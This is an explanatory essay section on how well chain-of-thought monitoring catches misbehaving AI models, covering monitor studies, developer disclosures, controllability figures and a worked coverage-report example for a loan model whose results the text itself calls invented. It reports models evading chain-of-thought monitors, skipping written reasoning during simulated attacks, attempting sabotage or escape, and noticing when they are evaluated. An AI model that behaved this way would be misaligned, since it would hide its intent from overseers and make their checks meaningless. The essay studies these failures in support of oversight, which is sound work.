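Other studies suggest that access to a model's reasoning does help monitors. OpenAI reports that in 13 evaluations across 24 environments, monitoring a model's reasoning was "far more effective" than monitoring its outputs alone. Exame cites research presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, in which the reasoning revealed problems that monitors missed when they saw only the actions. The blogger thezvi notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that monitors with access to both actions and reasoning could still catch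 particular attempts at sabotage or escape by the new model.

These results are compatible because a chain of thought may contain a plan to break the rules or a persuasive reason why no rule applies, and a single average can't describe both cases. The practical answer is to run the monitor twice, once with the actions alone and once with the reasoning added, and flag a record if either run flags it. In AISI's simulation, this rule would have missed at most 19% of violations. If the two runs' errors were independent, it would have missed about 10%, though independence is unlikely when the same model does both. The rule also produces more false alarms.

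### What developers disclose

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, examined what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published by mid-October 2026. They want developers to report five indicators:

- whether qualified outsiders can see the raw chain of thought and relevant details of the model's architecture
- how easily a person can follow the text
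- how faithful it is on a range of tests
- what share of harmful behaviour evades the monitor
- how much better a monitor does with the reasoning than with actions alone

Each of the five indicators has been reported by at least one developer, but no developer reports all five. The last indicator was the negative one in AISI's simulation. Most published figures come from developers' private tests, and there is no standard method, so outsiders cannot compare companies or easily repeat the tests. Davies and Bearman recommend repeating the audit with evaluators working inside the companies or with an independent verification body.

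All three companies have disclosed concerns about monitoring their own models. OpenAI wrote that GPT-6 Astra shows "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability". Google DeepMind called monitoring Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging compared to past models", though it still describes the text as legible and informative. Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its Mythos models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra anyway, in September 2026, which Davies and Bearman take as a sign that reputational pressure may not be enough.

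OpenAI measures *controllability*, or how often a model can change its chain of thought when told to. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that, for texts of roughly a thousand tokens (words or parts of words), GPT-5.5 Thinking succeeded in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra in 60.9%. In some successful simulated attacks, GPT-6 Astra wrote no chain of thought and only used its tools, so a monitor that read only the reasoning would have had nothing to inspect.

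In November, OpenAI researchers studied what drives this trend (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*). They measured controllability and how much a model can do without writing any reasoning. Models that predicted text better after their initial training could do more without written reasoning, as could models with certain architectural changes. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, could increase controllability, and so could training on text written by other models. The researchers expect chains of thought to become harder to monitor as models become more capable.

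They call both measures imperfect proxies, with good reason, since Inc. Russia reports that in separate tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading a monitor. The jump from 16.1% to 60.9% is therefore a warning about what a model could do, but it doesn't measure what monitors now miss. The overview of the GPT-6.2 card, which thezvi quotes, gives more direct evidence. It describes GPT-6.2 Astra as better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests.

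Test results may also not carry over to real use. Exame describes another OpenAI study from November, in which six models wrote that they suspected they were being evaluated in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, depending on the model. In real coding sessions, the range was 4.6% to 23.5%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a broader caution in a correction added six days after publication: "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

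### A coverage report for the loan model

A *coverage report* records what the examiner did and did not test when checking a particular claim. Take the language model that writes notes before it decides, and suppose that it now reads the whole application file. The bank follows whichever decision the model assigns the higher probability, and claims that nothing in the file except income, debt and postcode affected last year's decisions. All the results below are invented.

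| Entry | What the examiner reports |
|---|---|
| Claim | With income, debt and postcode unchanged, no other details in the file would have changed any of last year's 3,000 decisions |
| Model | Last year's version, with full access; rerunning the 3,000 files reproduced every recorded decision |
| Inputs covered | For each applicant, the rest of the file replaced with that of ten randomly chosen applicants, which gives 30,000 altered files |
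| Channels checked singly | File: altered while the old notes stayed in place. Notes: a monitor searched all 3,000 for other factors. Activations: ablation of one feature related to home value |
| Channels checked jointly | File and notes: the model wrote new notes for each altered file. Combinations of internal parts: not tested |
| Metric and result | Decisions changed: 0 of 30,000 with old notes, 0 of 30,000 with new notes. Largest change in the probability of refusal: 8 percentage points |
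| Known false all-clears | On 100 files with a planted extra factor, altering the file missed 20, reading the notes missed 20, and both missed the same 12 |
| Gaps | New applications, later versions of the model, letters to applicants, details that matter only in combinations the swaps didn't produce |

The zero is strong evidence for the claim as written. If more than one in 10,000 such swaps changed a decision, 30,000 random swaps would have had at least a 95% chance of finding one. But the 8 points show that other details influence the model, though not enough to reverse a decision in these files. It would therefore be false for the bank to shorten its claim to "the model uses only income, debt and postcode".

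Together, the two checks missed 12 of the 100 planted factors, or 12%. An examiner who assumed the checks were independent would have reported 4%. With 100 planted cases, the true miss rate for factors like these could be anywhere from about 6% to 20%. The examiner should also look at the 12 files where both checks missed the factor. If the factor shifted the probability without reversing the decision, and the notes never mentioned it, a third check that records probabilities would catch more than another reader of the notes.

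The table has to include "Not tested", because a reader could easily assume that 60,000 clean runs also covered combinations of internal parts. Those runs don't show how the model would behave if one part stopped compensating for another, which could happen after further training. The lack of testing on letters matters most to the refused applicant, because the examiner has checked what affected the bank's decisions but not whether her letter includes it, and nobody else has checked that either.
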